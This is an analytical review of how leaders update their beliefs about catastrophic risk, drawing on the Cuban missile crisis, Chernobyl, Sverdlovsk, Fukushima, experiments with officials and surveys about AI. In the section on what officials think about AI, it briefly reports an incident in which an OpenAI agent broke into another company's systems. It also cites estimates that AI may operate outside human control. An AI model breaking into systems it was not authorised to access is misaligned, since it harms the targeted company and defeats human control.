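Kennedy had said he would attack any missile site that shot down a U-2, but when one did, he decided not to. That evening he secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey, although most of his advisers wanted to promise only that the United States would not invade Cuba. The missiles were obsolete, so the United States lost little militarily by giving them up. But the offer could have hurt Kennedy badly with voters and allies if it had become known, so he told only a few advisers and swore them to secrecy.

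Khrushchev was frightened too. Fidel Castro had sent him a letter that in effect urged him to launch a nuclear attack if the Americans invaded, and Khrushchev later told his ambassador in Havana that news of it had helped force him to accept Kennedy's terms. But he was already looking for a way out before the shocks of 27 October, which probably made him settle faster. He wrote both of his letters proposing a deal before he knew of Castro's letter or the shooting down of the U-2. Dobbs also found that he had turned his missile-carrying ships around more than a day before their supposed confrontation with the US Navy on 24 October.

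The next day each leader wrote to the other about losing control. Khrushchev complained that the stray U-2 could "push us to a fateful step". Kennedy replied that events had been approaching a point where they could have become unmanageable. Both men knew the world would read these letters, so Kennedy's behaviour on the 27th is better evidence of what he believed.

Kennedy had worried about war by miscalculation long before the Cuban missile crisis. He irritated Khrushchev by lecturing him about it at their 1961 summit in Vienna. Earlier in 1962 he had read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how the First World War began, and insisted that his aides read it too. Dobbs traces his distrust of military assurances to his service in the Second World War and to the Bay of Pigs. The crisis therefore mostly revealed a fear that Kennedy already had, though it probably made that fear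 stronger. His speechwriter Theodore Sorensen recalled him later saying that the odds of war had been between one in three and even, which is probably higher than he would have put them in September, before the crisis began.

Khrushchev may have changed his mind more. He had spent years making nuclear threats, apparently because he was sure that nobody would use the weapons. After the Cuban missile crisis, he stopped setting deadlines for the Western powers to leave Berlin. Perhaps he stopped only because his gamble had failed, but he had also just seen his own officers disobey him, which gave him good reason to think that threats were more dangerous than he had assumed.

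The measure most closely connected to the crisis was the hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow that the two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up. During the crisis their messages had taken hours to arrive, and Khrushchev had resorted to broadcasting his on the radio. American officials had already proposed such a link in the spring of 1962, but the crisis persuaded both sides to act on the idea.

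Kennedy was interested in a ban on nuclear tests long before the Cuban missile crisis. He had supported one as a senator, and the talks grew out of a pause in testing that Khrushchev began in 1958 and Eisenhower joined five months later, according to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021). In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union a draft that banned tests everywhere except underground. The three countries signed a treaty with much the same terms a year later. The crisis made the treaty politically easier for Kennedy, because he had just made the Soviet Union remove its missiles and could sign an agreement with Moscow without looking weak.

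Neither leader's fear stopped the arms race. Soon after the Cuban crisis, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, told an American official that the United States would never get away with it again. Khrushchev's successors drew a different lesson from the crisis, that a weaker country has to back down, and they built a huge force of long-range missiles.

### Gorbachev and Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. In an article for the twentieth anniversary, Gorbachev (2006) wrote that the accident "opened my eyes like nothing else" and made it much easier to imagine what a nuclear bomb would do. He added that a single Soviet SS-18 missile could contain a hundred Chernobyls.

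But on 15 January 1986, more than three months before the accident, Gorbachev had already proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the year 2000, as he mentions in the same article. In his first public remarks on Chernobyl, the television address published as *Выступление М.С.Горбачева по советскому телевидению (Чернобыль)* (1986), he said that the accident had further strengthened the leadership's conviction that its proposals were right. The speech had a political purpose, but its claim is more modest than the one he made twenty years later and fits the dates better.

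The men who wrote the January proposal probably thought it was only propaganda, and if it was, it would be poor evidence of Gorbachev's earlier beliefs. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace it to a small group on the Soviet General Staff, who had a draft ready by mid-1985. They thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse. If the Americans accepted, the Soviet Union would still have more tanks and soldiers in Europe.

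Gorbachev seems to have taken the plan more seriously than the people who drafted it did. He had met Reagan in Geneva that November and found that Reagan really wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, so he thought the proposal might succeed. Three days after the announcement, his aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary that Gorbachev seemed to have decided to end the arms race "at all costs". Chernyaev also gave an economic reason for the decision, that the country could not revive under the burden of the arms race. He later saw the plan as mainly military propaganda, but the diary entry records what someone close to Gorbachev thought at the time.

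At a private Politburo session on 5 June 1986, Gorbachev said that one or two more accidents like Chernobyl would be worse than a total nuclear war (Chernyaev, 1986, *CC CPSU Politburo Session, June 5, 1986*). He cannot have meant this literally if he also believed that one missile could contain a hundred Chernobyls. He was trying to frighten officials who had started to treat the clean-up as routine. On 3 July he called the accident "close to the use of a weapon of mass destruction" (*Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl*, 1986).

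These notes are better evidence that Gorbachev changed his mind about his own experts. He told the assembled ministers and scientists that they had always said everything was under control and had expected the leadership to look up to them as "gods". When a deputy minister, Meshkov, insisted that the reactor was safe if operators followed the rules, Gorbachev said Meshkov was defending his own reputation and suggested dismissing him. He also said that reactors of this type should be banned. Yet when an energy official said that some of them would have to close, Gorbachev replied that this was not serious, because the country needed the electricity.

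Chernobyl may still have affected Gorbachev's policy on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had stopped testing them in the summer of 1985, but in April 1986, after another American test, it said it was no longer bound by this moratorium. In his television address on 14 May, Gorbachev extended the moratorium until 6 August, the anniversary of Hiroshima. A Western diplomat quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet extends test ban. Cites Chernobyl as ominous warning* called this "a rather naked attempt to take propaganda advantage". But Gorbachev kept extending it. In August he extended it to the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986), although the United States was still testing and his military was falling behind.

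Historians who think the Chernobyl accident mattered stress its moral effect. Zubok argues in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that before the accident, Gorbachev saw disarmament mainly as a way to improve relations with the West and free up money for reform. Afterwards, Zubok writes, the Soviet leadership saw it for the first time as a moral duty. In the autumn of 1986, Gorbachev offered Reagan larger concessions than any earlier Soviet leader had made, and in 1987 he signed a treaty on medium-range missiles that required the Soviet Union to destroy many more weapons than the United States.

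Gorbachev's concessions angered his generals, so he probably meant them. The concessions are harder to attribute to Chernobyl, because in 1986 he was also telling the Politburo that the Soviet Union was at the limit of its capabilities and would lose a new arms race. His decision to negotiate on medium-range missiles separately, which made the 1987 treaty possible, followed a memo from his adviser Alexander Yakovlev about American elections.

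Gorbachev also used embarrassments to get his way. In May 1987 a young West German, Mathias Rust, flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the landing to replace the defence minister and remove other officers who opposed his arms policy, though nobody thinks it changed his own views. In *Gorbachev and the Chernobyl Disaster*, Zubok says that a year earlier he had similarly made scapegoats of the nuclear industry's elderly leaders and used the accident to argue that the whole Soviet system was sick.

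The accident therefore seems to have changed what Gorbachev thought about reactors and the people who ran them. It also strengthened his existing view of nuclear weapons and made it politically easier for him to act on it. He did not turn against nuclear power entirely, since Gorbachev (2011) wrote that the world could not "simply reject nuclear energy".

### Yeltsin and the anthrax leak

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, who later became Russia's first president, was then the region's Communist Party chief.

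In May 1992 Yeltsin told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that military research had caused the outbreak. By his account, he had learned this from the KGB and complained to its head, Yuri Andropov, who had the defence minister order the site to close. He said he believed it had closed, and later found out that the military had moved the work elsewhere. Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had lobbied Nixon's White House, took a team to the city that year. They showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, which confirmed what Yeltsin said about the cause.

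Yeltsin later said he had objected, but no record from 1979 shows him protesting. Local officials under him had repeated the cover story about tainted meat, so he had an obvious reason to remember objecting. If he did learn the truth then, he kept quiet for about thirteen years. His silence is weak evidence of what he believed, because a regional party chief who exposed a secret weapons programme would have lost his job and perhaps his freedom.

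By 1992 the incentives had changed. Yeltsin wanted Western money and recognition, and he could blame the programme on the Soviet Union, which no longer existed. Britain and the United States already knew a good deal about it from a Soviet scientist who had defected in 1989. They had raised it with Gorbachev, who did not admit to it despite what he had said about openness after Chernobyl.

Yeltsin also signed a decree in April 1992 banning work on biological weapons, and that September his government agreed to let British and American inspectors visit Russian sites. But he left the military in charge of its own laboratories, and the visits ended within a few years without foreigners ever seeing the main military ones. The leak probably convinced him that the programme was dangerous, since he had little other reason to single it out so early in his presidency. But the collapse of the Soviet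 Union allowed him to say so.

### Merkel and Kan after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, had a doctorate in quantum chemistry and had once been the minister responsible for reactor safety. Less than five months earlier, her coalition had voted to keep Germany's reactors running for an average of 12 more years. Three days after the tsunami she suspended that extension, and the seven oldest reactors soon shut down. By the end of June parliament had voted to close all of Germany's reactors by 2022.

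Angela Merkel told the Bundestag, the German parliament, on 9 June 2011 that Fukushima had changed her attitude to nuclear energy. She had previously accepted the small remaining risk of a disaster because she was convinced that none would happen in a high-technology country with high safety standards. Everyone knew that Germany would not have a tsunami like Japan's, she said, but the accident had raised doubts about whether anyone could rely on such risk estimates at all.

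This argument is reasonable. Suppose experts estimate that a reactor will have a catastrophic accident once in 100,000 years of operation. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 14,000 years, so if that estimate was right, the chance of two or more such accidents was only about 1 percent. Chernobyl and Fukushima are therefore strong evidence that the estimate was too low for the world's reactors overall. They are weaker evidence about German reactors, which had a different design from Chernobyl's and faced no tsunamis. Merkel could presumably dismiss Chernobyl as a Soviet failure, but she could not dismiss an accident in Japan that way. In Jervis's terms, she had known that such accidents happened but had not thought they could happen in a country like hers.

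The main rival explanation is that she was trying to win an election. The state of Baden-Württemberg was due to vote on 27 March, less than two weeks after she suspended the extension. Her party had governed there since 1953, and most Germans had disliked the extension even before the accident. According to minutes leaked to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, her economics minister told business leaders that the coming elections were putting politicians under pressure, so their decisions were not always rational. He said the minutes misreported him. Her party lost the state anyway to a coalition led by the Greens.

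The March election explains the speed of the suspension better than it explains the law that closed the reactors. If Merkel had only wanted to get through the election, she could have let the suspension lapse in June. Her own reactor safety commission gave her a reason to in May, when it reported that German plants were in most respects sturdier than Fukushima. But she might have passed the same law for purely political reasons, since public opinion was still strongly against nuclear power and closing the reactors deprived the Greens of their best issue. Her government also had a plan ready, because an earlier government had passed a law in 2002 that would have closed the last reactors at about the same time.

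Merkel probably revised her view of the risk. Her reasons were specific, they suited someone with scientific training, and she kept to them in memoirs published in 2024, when high energy prices had made closing the nuclear plants much less popular. But we have no private record from March 2011 showing that she changed her mind before considering the politics. If she had drawn the same conclusion in a country that supported nuclear power, she might well have asked only for better safety equipment.

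Japan's prime minister, Naoto Kan, was much closer to the disaster. He had also studied physics, and in June 2010 his government had adopted a plan to build at least 14 more reactors. During the first days of the accident he worried that workers would have to abandon the plant. He asked Shunsuke Kondo, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, to describe the worst that could happen, and received a short paper on 25 March.

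Kondo considered what would happen if another explosion drove the workers away and the pools holding used fuel then failed one after another. The government might have to evacuate everyone within 170 kilometres of the plant and allow voluntary evacuation up to 250 kilometres away, an area that included Tokyo. Kan later said that about 50 million people lived within 250 kilometres, and that he had doubted whether Japan could survive as a functioning country. Officials kept Kondo's paper secret for months.

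Kan said he had already imagined losing Tokyo when he asked for the paper, so it confirmed his fear and added exact distances. In May he dropped the plan for new reactors and asked a power company to shut down the Hamaoka plant, which stands in an area where scientists expected a large earthquake. In July he called for a Japan without nuclear power. He was deeply unpopular and had only just survived a vote of no confidence, and his critics said he was trying to save his job. But his own ministers objected to the speech and he had to describe it as his personal view, so it did little to help him stay in office. He resigned that summer and went on campaigning against nuclear power for years.

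Among these leaders, the evidence that living through an event changed someone's mind is strongest for Kan. His earlier policy is on record, his position changed greatly within weeks, and he kept his new belief after it had stopped being useful. But Merkel, who watched the accident from Germany, had much more effect on policy. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, whereas Kan's successor restarted two reactors in 2012 and later governments returned to supporting nuclear power. Merkel had a parliamentary majority and an old phase-out plan to return to, while Kan's government was divided and had no easy way to replace the electricity.

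### When a near miss is reassuring

A near miss can also persuade people that they are safe. In experiments published in 2008, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to steer an imaginary Mars rover through bad weather. Those who heard that earlier rovers had come through similar storms undamaged were more willing to drive on, even though everyone was given the same probability of damage. They seem to have treated good luck as a sign that the danger was small.

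Surviving a crisis is some evidence of safety, but usually not much. Suppose a president thinks her country's nuclear controls are equally likely to be sturdy, with a 1 percent chance of war in each crisis, or fragile, with a 30 percent chance. She should put the chance of war in the next crisis at 15.5 percent. If that crisis ends without war, the chance that the controls are sturdy rises to about 59 percent, and her estimate for the following crisis falls only to 13 percent.

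The president should also consider what happened during the crisis. Suppose planes strayed and officers disobeyed orders, and among crises that end peacefully, such mishaps are three times as likely when the controls are fragile as when they are sound. Her estimate of the chance that the controls are fragile should then rise to about 21 percent. If she looks only at the peaceful ending, she will feel safer after events that should worry her.

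Some of Kennedy's advisers seem to have made this mistake. When Khrushchev gave in, one of them told Kennedy he was now "ten feet tall" and should step into a border war between China and India. Kennedy replied that his new stature would last about a week. Dobbs agrees with the historian Eliot Cohen that success in Cuba made these men overconfident about managing crises. In their view, the men carried this confidence into Vietnam, where they expected carefully measured bombing to send signals that North Vietnam would understand. Clark Clifford, who became defence secretary in 1968, made the same point in his memoirs.

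They also did not know how lucky they had been, because Kennedy had judged the danger without some of the most frightening evidence. Robert McNamara had told him that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet technicians in Cuba, when there were about 43,000 troops. The troops had around a hundred short-range nuclear warheads, which American officials learned about only in 1992. Sherwin writes that an invasion would have started a nuclear war. Dobbs says more cautiously that Soviet commanders might have used these weapons, whatever their orders.

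The Soviet nuclear industry had many warnings before Chernobyl. A similar reactor near Leningrad had an accident in 1975, and one of Chernobyl's reactors had another in 1982. The energy minister admitted to the Politburo in July 1986 that nobody had properly studied either accident. In the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986), Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, counts 104 emergency shutdowns at Chernobyl in the previous five-year plan, about a third of them due to staff negligence. He said that the people in charge had got away with everything, and that their mistaken confidence in the absolute safety of nuclear power had become "a dangerous conviction".

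Leaders often cannot correct this, because the people who know how close a disaster came may prefer not to tell them. For three years, Dobbs asked the US Air Force for records of the U-2 that strayed over the Soviet Union, but he received none. The air force recorded the flight as "100 percent successful" in the official history of the pilot's unit and left out the thousand-mile detour.

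## Statistical comparisons of leaders and experiments with officials

Case histories can never fully show what changed a leader's mind, because nobody can rerun the Cuban missile crisis or the Fukushima accident with a different leader in office. Researchers address this in two ways. Some compare large numbers of leaders who came to power with different pasts. Others give evidence to randomly chosen mayors, councillors or legislators and compare them with colleagues who did not receive it. Because the evidence is assigned at random, the two groups should start with similar beliefs, advisers and political interests, which rules out most rival explanations for a change of mind. The researchers also count the officials who were unmoved, whereas historians mostly hear about successful persuasion.

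### Leaders' lives before they took office

The political scientists Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis collected information on the childhood, education, jobs, families and military service of leaders who held office between 1875 and 2004. *Introducing the LEAD Dataset* gives the number of leaders as over 2,000. Horowitz and Stam then looked at which leaders started armed disputes with other countries. *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* reports that the most likely to do so were former rebels and leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat.

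This fits Jervis's view that people learn most from events they lived through. A plausible explanation is that soldiers who never see combat become familiar with force without learning how much harm it does. But people are not randomly assigned to armies or rebellions. Someone who joins a rebellion was probably always willing to take large risks, in which case the rebellion did not cause that willingness. Averages are also a poor guide to any one person. Eisenhower spent most of his working life in the army and never fought at the front, yet in 1958 he restrained his commanders.

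Matthew Fuhrmann and Horowitz studied nuclear weapons in the same way, and report in *The Unexpected Factor That Predicts Nuclear Proliferation* (2015) that former rebels are more likely than other leaders to want the bomb. Mao Zedong, for example, spent two decades fighting for power before he started China's nuclear programme. A leader who has fought to control a country may care more about its independence and put less trust in an ally's promise to protect it.

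Both studies measure leaders' actions rather than their beliefs. A former rebel who builds a bomb may dread nuclear war as much as anyone, as Truman did. The studies are therefore most useful as evidence about the dispositions leaders bring to office. Two presidents who hear the same briefing may have begun with very different estimates of the risk because of what happened to them at 25. A similar data set of briefings would be better evidence of how leaders change their minds, but it would be much harder to build.

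### Brazilian mayors and tax letters

The best experimental evidence that research can change both beliefs and policy comes from Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over local policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments at conferences organised by a national association of municipalities.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 764 local officials, almost half of them mayors. Each official estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then offer lottery tickets for a trip to the United States in exchange for the result of a real study. The researchers gave most officials the result regardless of how many tickets they offered, so the experiment was not limited to the keenest.

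On average, the officials moved about 30 percent of the way from their old estimate to the study's result. A mayor who expected a gain of 0.5 standard deviations and then read about a study that found 0.2 would typically have lowered her estimate to about 0.4. About a quarter of the officials did not change their estimates. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials gave extra weight to good news or to results that confirmed what they already thought, but warn that these tests were imprecise.

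The officials paid too little attention to how much evidence supported each result. One study had 1,420 participants in Colombia and another had 130 in Jamaica. Under Bayes' rule, the officials should have given the Colombian study about 11 times as much weight as the Jamaican one, relative to their own prior beliefs, but they gave it only 1.8 times as much. If leaders make the same mistake, they may take a rough guess about deaths in a pandemic almost as seriously as a well-tested estimate.

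The other experiment tested whether information changes policy. The researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors attending a 2016 conference to a 45-minute session on tax collection. The presenter explained that letters reminding people to pay their taxes had raised payments in several studies. About 38 percent of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities to ask whether they were sending reminders.

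About 32 percent of the municipalities in the uninvited group were doing so. Attending the session raised the probability by about 10 percentage points. To estimate this effect, the researchers compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, then adjusted for attendance, because the mayors who came were probably more interested in taxes than those who stayed away. If 38 percent of a group attended, a 10-point effect on them would raise the whole group's average by about 4 points. The estimate is rather uncertain, and the data are consistent with anything from no effect to an increase of about 21 points.

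The session also had a lasting effect on beliefs. Mayors who attended still gave more accurate estimates of how well the letters worked, and so did their tax officials, who had not attended. Mayors who could not stand for re-election seem to have responded about as much as the others, which suggests that mayors were not acting only to win votes.

But tax letters are among the easiest policies to recommend, because they cost little, bring in money and offend few people. The researchers also accept that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well.

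### Briefings and expert opinion in American politics

The political scientist Adam Zelizer tested briefings closer to those that presidents receive. According to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), he briefed state legislators on pending bills, and both they and the legislators who shared their offices became more likely to co-sponsor those bills. Christian Fong studied legislators who moved to a new committee mid-term. Their usual allies began to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects, presumably because the allies now considered them better informed. In both studies, information reached some politicians through a colleague they trusted, much as Meselson's arguments reached Nixon through Kissinger.

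Lee (2022), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed a wider range of people. He invited a random sample of American state and local policymakers, told them what experts had concluded about three policy debates, and found that their own positions moved towards the experts'. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran his analysis on the same data and got almost exactly the same results. They note that the effect held across parties and did not depend on which way the evidence pointed. Their reanalysis is good evidence that Lee analysed his data correctly, but it does not show that other officials would respond in the same way. The survey is also limited because changing an answer has no consequences for a politician.

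*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports experiments with policymakers and researchers at events held with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Policymakers expected better results from development programmes than researchers did, and were more certain, even though they said they knew less about the programmes. When participants saw the results of real evaluations, they changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad news, and took little account of how uncertain the results were.

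This conflicts with the Brazilian finding that officials treated good and bad news alike, though the Brazilian test was imprecise and could have missed a moderate bias. If Vivalt and Coville are right and the bias extends to dangers, we would expect leaders to accept reassurance more readily than warnings. But "good news" in their experiments meant that a programme worked better than expected, and officials may have a professional interest in believing that. Unless her government is paying for the laboratory that made a virus, a president has no such interest in believing that the virus is harmless.

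### Evidence that contradicts a politician's own side

Martin Baekgaard and other Danish researchers found that politicians could misread even simple figures when they disliked what the figures showed. In November 2014 they invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take a survey, and 954 did. The councillors first answered questions about whether public or private organisations should provide public services, which Danish politicians often argue about. They then saw made-up figures on two suppliers and judged which had performed better.

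In one version, councillors saw how many parents were satisfied or dissatisfied with each of two schools. From these numbers they could calculate that 84 percent were satisfied with one school and 75 percent with the other. Some councillors saw the schools labelled only A and B, while others saw the same figures with one school labelled public and the other private. Those who saw the public and private labels were more likely to choose the wrong school when the right answer conflicted with their politics.

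This is stronger evidence of bias than a disagreement after a briefing would be, because the councillors only had to say which school did better according to the figures they were given, and the correct answer didn't depend on their prior beliefs.

The researchers had expected more evidence to help, because earlier work with ordinary voters had suggested that people resist a few unwelcome facts but give way once there are enough of them. In another experiment, they varied how much information the councillors saw, but the same supplier was always better. Contrary to their prediction, the councillors' political views influenced their answers more when they saw more information. A survey of 1,006 Danish citizens two years later produced broadly similar results.

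The experiment does not show why this happened. Perhaps more figures give people more chances to find one that seems to support their side. Councillors also lost nothing if they chose the wrong school in the experiment, whereas a councillor who gave a real contract to the worse supplier might have to answer to angry parents.

Making politicians explain themselves does not seem to help either. Christensen and Moynihan asked Danish councillors and members of the public to justify their readings of such evidence. This reduced bias among the public, but the councillors were more resistant. The researchers lean towards thinking that the job made them resistant, rather than that resistant people enter politics. If the latter were true, members of the public who were most interested in politics should have behaved most like politicians, but the requirement worked best on them. The researchers call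 this evidence only suggestive. If the job does increase resistance, presidents and prime ministers, who have usually spent decades in politics, may be harder to correct than the councillors were.

*More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) compared American officials with the public. The officials knew more facts but were just as divided along party lines about what the facts were, so knowledge alone does not remove partisan division.

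Differences between the experiments may explain why the Danish results seem to conflict with Lee's finding that officials accept expert evidence whatever their party. Lee told his officials what experts had concluded, which left less room for misreading than the raw numbers the Danish councillors had to interpret. The Danish researchers also chose a subject that would provoke an emotional reaction, while the Brazilian officials were considering a children's programme that no party had made its own. A more recent experiment with American local officials, described in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, also found that strong evidence can shift attitudes. So politicians can probably follow evidence on most subjects, but much less well when the evidence is complicated and the subject is part of their political identity.

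Politicians are much harder to recruit for experiments than ordinary people, so it is useful to know whether results from the public also apply to them. Joshua Kertzer collected experiments that researchers had run in parallel on political elites and on the public. According to *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, the two groups responded significantly differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons, or about 12 percent. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) quotes Kertzer's conclusion that many gaps in attitudes come from "basic compositional differences" and not from expertise. Elites are, for example, older and better educated than the public.

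This gives some support for the idea that studies of students and voters, such as those on how people misremember their old beliefs, also apply to leaders. But researchers can miss a difference because too few politicians took part. The elites in these experiments were also mostly legislators, officials and others who agreed to take part, and a head of government may differ from them in ways nobody has measured.

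### What officials think about AI

No published experiment seems to have tested whether evidence changes officials' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe. The closest is by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who tested how American state legislators reacted to different ways of presenting AI. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (LSE, 2024) reports that narratives about AI were as persuasive as expert information. This suggests that people can interest officials in AI about as well with stories as with expertise, but the result may not hold for warnings about loss of control, because the narratives were about social, ethical and economic effects.

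Surveys are much better at showing what officials believe than why they believe it. One research team surveyed 524 American local elected officials in April and May 2022, and 504 officials a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, so comparing them is a rough test of how officials' views changed once anyone could try a powerful AI system. Support for regulating AI rose, especially among Republicans. But by the second survey there had also been months of alarming news coverage, and some officials may have wanted regulation because they worried about lost jobs or faked videos, not catastrophe.

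AI may become a partisan issue. Schiff (2025), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates over particular laws. He notes that early American policymaking on AI looked bipartisan but that later events raised doubts about whether this would last. If the Danish results apply to AI, evidence about its dangers will have less effect on politicians once the parties have taken opposite sides, so anyone hoping to persuade them would do better to start before that happens.

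Many surveys of politicians cover effects of AI other than catastrophic risks. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI*, for example, compares 1,100 Canadian local politicians with 5,510 of their constituents and finds systematic differences in how they think AI will affect firms, consumers and workers. Officials are also starting to consult AI systems. In a survey of 2,060 American federal policymakers and senior staff, reported in Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), 27 percent said AI informed their views on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025, which put it on a par with experts and web searches. AI systems may therefore now serve partly as gatekeepers of the information officials receive, including information about AI.

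The most detailed figures on catastrophic risk come from *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Most were current or former officials, including former under secretaries and retired generals. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. One in four put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 10 percent or more. The survey also asked how much catastrophic risk they would accept, and 61 percent of those who answered both questions thought the actual risk was at or above their limit.

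These numbers are striking but easy to exaggerate. A person who thinks the risk is 1 percent, and is willing to accept 1 percent, counts towards the 61 percent. The median estimate was 33 percent, so the typical respondent thought AI would probably not escape human control within ten years. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that one of the survey's organisers nevertheless said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" it would. Among threats AI posed to national security, 72 percent of respondents ranked deliberate misuse by adversaries in their top three, while 39 percent chose people gradually handing over control.

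The sample is also unlikely to be typical of national security officials. The organisers recruited through their professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Of the respondents, 85 percent worked on AI's risks and opportunities. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, supported the project. About a third of the 350 people invited took part, so the result could depend heavily on who answered. On the extreme assumption that no one who failed to respond thought the risk had reached their limit, the share among those invited would be about 19 percent, instead of the 61 percent found among respondents.

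The survey asked each person only once, so it cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. It closed just before a widely reported incident in which an AI agent from OpenAI broke into another company's systems, so repeating it with the same people would be especially useful for showing how much a real event changes the views of people who already know the subject well. Campaigners have reported persuading British lawmakers in meetings about AI, but *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* gives figures without a comparison group.

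### How the experiments compare with the historical cases

None of these experiments included a president or prime minister. No participant had to consider giving up a weapon that a rival would keep, or closing an industry that employed their voters. Most researchers measured beliefs within minutes of presenting the evidence, and the Brazilian tax study is unusual in following up after a year or more. The experiments are therefore most useful for showing how evidence can affect officials when they have little reason to resist it.

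Under those conditions, ordinary written evidence changes minds fairly often. Like the cases of Johnson's slides and Reagan's memos, this counts against the prediction that leaders respond mainly to vivid experiences. The Schiffs' experiment also counts against it, because stories did only as well as expert information.

The Brazilian experiment also resembles the successful briefings on germ weapons, cyberattack and climate change, in which people the audience had reason to trust offered a remedy that required little. No experiment described here gave two groups of officials the same evidence about a danger, then offered one group an easy remedy and the other a burdensome one. Such an experiment would directly test whether the burden of acting changes what politicians believe. The evidence for that idea now comes mostly from cases like Thatcher's, in which the remedy, her advisers and her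 political position all changed together.

The clearest conflict is over whether more evidence changes a committed politician's mind. Jervis expected a large amount of contrary evidence to be hard to explain away if it arrived all at once, but the Danish councillors did worse when they received more evidence. Thatcher behaved much like the councillors when she turned against climate policy while the science was growing stronger.

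Merkel and Kan, who turned against nuclear power after Fukushima, are the main counterexamples. But they had seen a real accident and had to make decisions about reactors while voters watched, rather than simply receiving more of the same kind of evidence. The Danish experiment contained nothing like that, so it does not refute Jervis. It does suggest that an adviser who has failed to persuade a committed leader with ten pages of figures should not expect to succeed with fifty. One plain finding that answers the leader's objection would probably be more persuasive, as the comparison of computer simulations with measured temperatures may have been for Johnson.

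## American presidents and the risks of advanced AI

The officials in these experiments risked little by changing their answers, but Joe Biden and Donald Trump had to judge the danger of advanced AI while American companies were investing heavily in it and China was trying to catch up. No tapes, minutes or diaries of their discussions are public yet, so the evidence comes from public remarks, official orders and what aides have told reporters.

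When reporters asked Biden in April 2023 whether AI was dangerous, he said it remained to be seen, but it could be. He met the heads of leading AI companies in May and a group of outside experts in June. He also saw AI-generated pictures of himself and his dog, and heard how software could imitate a person's voice from a few seconds of recording. One weekend at Camp David, he and Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, watched "Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One", in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

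The film came out in July, after those meetings, so it cannot have started Biden's interest. In October he signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. Reed told the story as Biden was signing the order, when it helped Biden look engaged, but Reed's claim is modest and fits the dates. Reagan apparently asked about computer security only because he had seen "WarGames", whereas Biden was already asking about AI. The fakes Biden saw were evidence that AI could be used for fraud and propaganda, so we can infer little from them about whether he thought it could cause a catastrophe.

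Trump had also found such fakes alarming. As a candidate in February 2024, he told Fox Business that AI was perhaps the most dangerous thing out there, and mentioned a faked video of himself praising a product. But he revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. At a Paris summit weeks later, his vice president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and said that countries would come out ahead in AI by building it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

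### The officials whom Mythos alarmed

In early 2026 the Trump administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, a leading AI company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", and Trump told every government agency to stop using its products. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations.

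The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn*, citing Politico, reports that officials had known about Mythos since February and by April were worried about what it could do to essential services and national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took his concerns about the financial system to Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who had seldom dealt with AI policy day to day. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes her as receptive, and she helped reopen contact with Anthropic.

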